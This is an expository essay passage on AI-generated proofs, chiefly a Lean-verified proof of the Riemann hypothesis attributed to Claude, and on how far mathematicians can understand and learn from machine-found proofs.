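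Claude wrote all the code and documentation for the shorter version, and ITHome reports that no mathematician had yet read it in full. One user said on ITHome that they had rebuilt about 70% of the proof in 35,000 lines with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, on a $100 subscription, before Anthropic's version appeared. This is a single unfinished attempt that nobody else has checked. If the account is accurate, a model from another company could rework Claude's proof within days, while experts were still trying to understand it. Lean makes such work much easier because the model can try a simplification and immediately check whether the proof still holds.

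### What number theorists have learned from it

Volunteers have produced a fairly clear outline of the original proof. The online guide *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into three stages.

The first stage shows that certain combinations of sums over primes can't exceed x^(1/2 + 9ε) for x between Y and Y^(3/2), where Y takes arbitrarily large values and ε is an arbitrarily small positive number. The second stage shows that a zero with real part greater than 1/2 would eventually make these combinations exceed that limit, so no such zero exists. The third stage uses a symmetry known to Riemann, which pairs each remaining zero at s with another at 1 − s. A zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6, which the second stage has ruled out. Every zero therefore has real part exactly 1/2.

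Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage, which uses the chains of theta lifts along with several other advanced theories. The second stage uses methods that specialists know well, and the third takes a few lines. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by November 22. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 further statements. It does not fully prove any of those statements, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for the hard part of the proof.

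Number theorists' comments from the first days agree with this. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) collects other reactions. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that the proof does nothing to answer the question "why?", and Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal called what Alpöge had released "garbled". James Maynard of Oxford thought it could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understood it properly.

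Mathematicians have mostly learned which areas of mathematics to look in. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who noted that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile told *Scientific American* that if people understood the proof, it would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics that had been only partly connected. That is a hope about what the proof contains, and nobody has yet reported using its ideas to prove something else.

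The experience with fluid equations suggests that writing proofs up for human readers might help people digest them. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, orders three results announced on November 20, all involving heavy use of AI, by how well people have digested them. A proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, comes first because Alpöge and two other mathematicians had written it up for human readers. The Riemann proof comes last.

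In September, Tao learned the main ideas of an earlier proof about fluids by telephone from Tristan Buckmaster, one of its human authors, and could then summarize the strategy in a few sentences (Tao 2026). The mathematicians add small, rapid ripples to a flow, and the slower motion amplifies each set of ripples until that set takes over and the next can begin. Tao already knew the approach, which other mathematicians had developed, and the authors had spent weeks reworking the AI's contributions. Even the Riemann proof's human author can't yet give a full explanation of that kind.

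### Matrix multiplication and the Unique Games Conjecture

People took up the ideas more quickly in two other cases. In October, OpenAI published an AI-generated method for multiplying very large matrices (square tables of numbers) in about n^2.25 steps, where n is the number of rows. Doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the method taught in school, which takes about n³ steps. Outside researchers have since re-proved the result. On November 24, OpenAI added a proof that 2.25 is the lowest possible exponent.

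A re-proof is much better evidence of understanding than a successful check, because the researchers had to build an argument of their own. But it doesn't show how much they learned from OpenAI's version, because knowing that a method exists, and how fast it is, already tells an expert what to look for. The researchers may also have used AI.

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released on October 6 with a version in Lean, concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns. A rule might be that x − y leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 10. Once x is known, the rule determines y (hence "unique"). If some solution satisfies every rule, it is easy to find by trying each value for one unknown and following the rules from there. The conjecture concerns puzzles where a few rules have to be broken. When the unknowns can take enough different values, it is NP-hard to distinguish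 puzzles in which almost all the rules can hold together from puzzles in which almost none can. (NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check.)

Researchers had spent two decades showing what would follow if the conjecture were true, and all of those results now hold. For example, a standard method for dividing a network into two parts always cuts at least 87.8% as many links as the best division, and we now know that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard. As with the Riemann hypothesis, people can rely on these consequences without reading the proof.

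Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction. To recognize this, an expert has to compare the idea with what others have tried, which takes less understanding than re-proving the result and much less than using the construction on another problem. Still, Moshkovitz could identify a central idea and say how it differed from earlier work, and mathematicians are only beginning to do that for the Riemann proof.

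### Whether solving problems is the right goal

On September 11, before any of these three proofs appeared, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics when they treat famous problems as benchmarks, because solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

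Proofs used to be a good proxy for explanations because, as Hindustan Times observes, convincing people that a result was true meant explaining why. Nobody could check a proof without following it, so rewarding mathematicians for proofs also rewarded them for explanations. Lean separates the two because it can check a proof that nobody has followed. RLVR has a similar effect, since it rewards only the final answer.

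One reply is that mathematicians should change what they reward. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026), who makes popular videos about mathematics, also starts from the idea that proofs are a proxy for understanding, and asks what should replace them. Sanderson proposes that universities give credit for new and compelling "motivated explanations", much as they have for solving open problems. Tao had argued for something similar in a lecture that summer. According to McBurnett, Tao wanted less emphasis on being first and more on "proof digestion", which includes writing explanations, reviewing proofs and eventually giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof".

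These proposals assume that people will explain the proofs, but Claude has already written a guide to its own proof. Models could take over much of this work too, although in tests by Li, Chen and colleagues they were poor at predicting what students find hard. Mathematicians may be needed to judge explanations for some time after they are no longer needed to judge proofs.

Another reply is that the famous problems were good choices even as benchmarks. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) quotes a March interview in which Tao said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving them should require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. If so, a machine's proof has to contain something worth learning, and the chains of theta lifts may be an example. Mathematicians could then still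 gain understanding from the proof, though late. The medalists' concern still applies if companies move on to the next problem and leave the explanation to others. Anthropic's employees produced a readable edition of the Riemann proof within five days, but few results are famous enough to attract such effort.

De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether AI might "solve" mathematics as many people believe it has solved chess and Go. Strong players of both games have learned from AI. But a Go program gives players graded feedback on their own ideas, which a proof checker can't do for mathematicians.

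### How far these cases can be generalized

McBurnett downloaded all the Lean proofs that OpenAI had released in October and ran checks on them, without claiming to understand any. So one person with the right software can check hundreds of machine-found proofs, but nothing similar exists for learning from them. Even the checking was incomplete. Torres notes that in mid-November many of OpenAI's results had not yet been through the tests for Buzzard's last two questions.

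People have closely studied only a handful of the most famous machine-found proofs, and those readers are among the world's leading experts. An ordinary result would attract fewer volunteers and might never get a readable edition, but ordinary proofs are usually much shorter and rely on fewer theories, so each might be easier to learn from. The reactions to the Riemann proof come from its first two weeks. Mathematicians often need years to absorb a difficult human proof, so a slow start isn't a sign that machine-found proofs are harder to learn from.

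These results also cannot be traced to reinforcement learning alone. Alpöge did not say in his announcement which version of Claude he had used, and the proof came from months of work that combined a model, a specialist's guidance and Lean's feedback. Nobody has compared the proof with what the same model would have written before RLVR. Long formal proofs are hard to read even when people write them, so the 17 million lines are not evidence that training made Claude's reasoning harder to follow.
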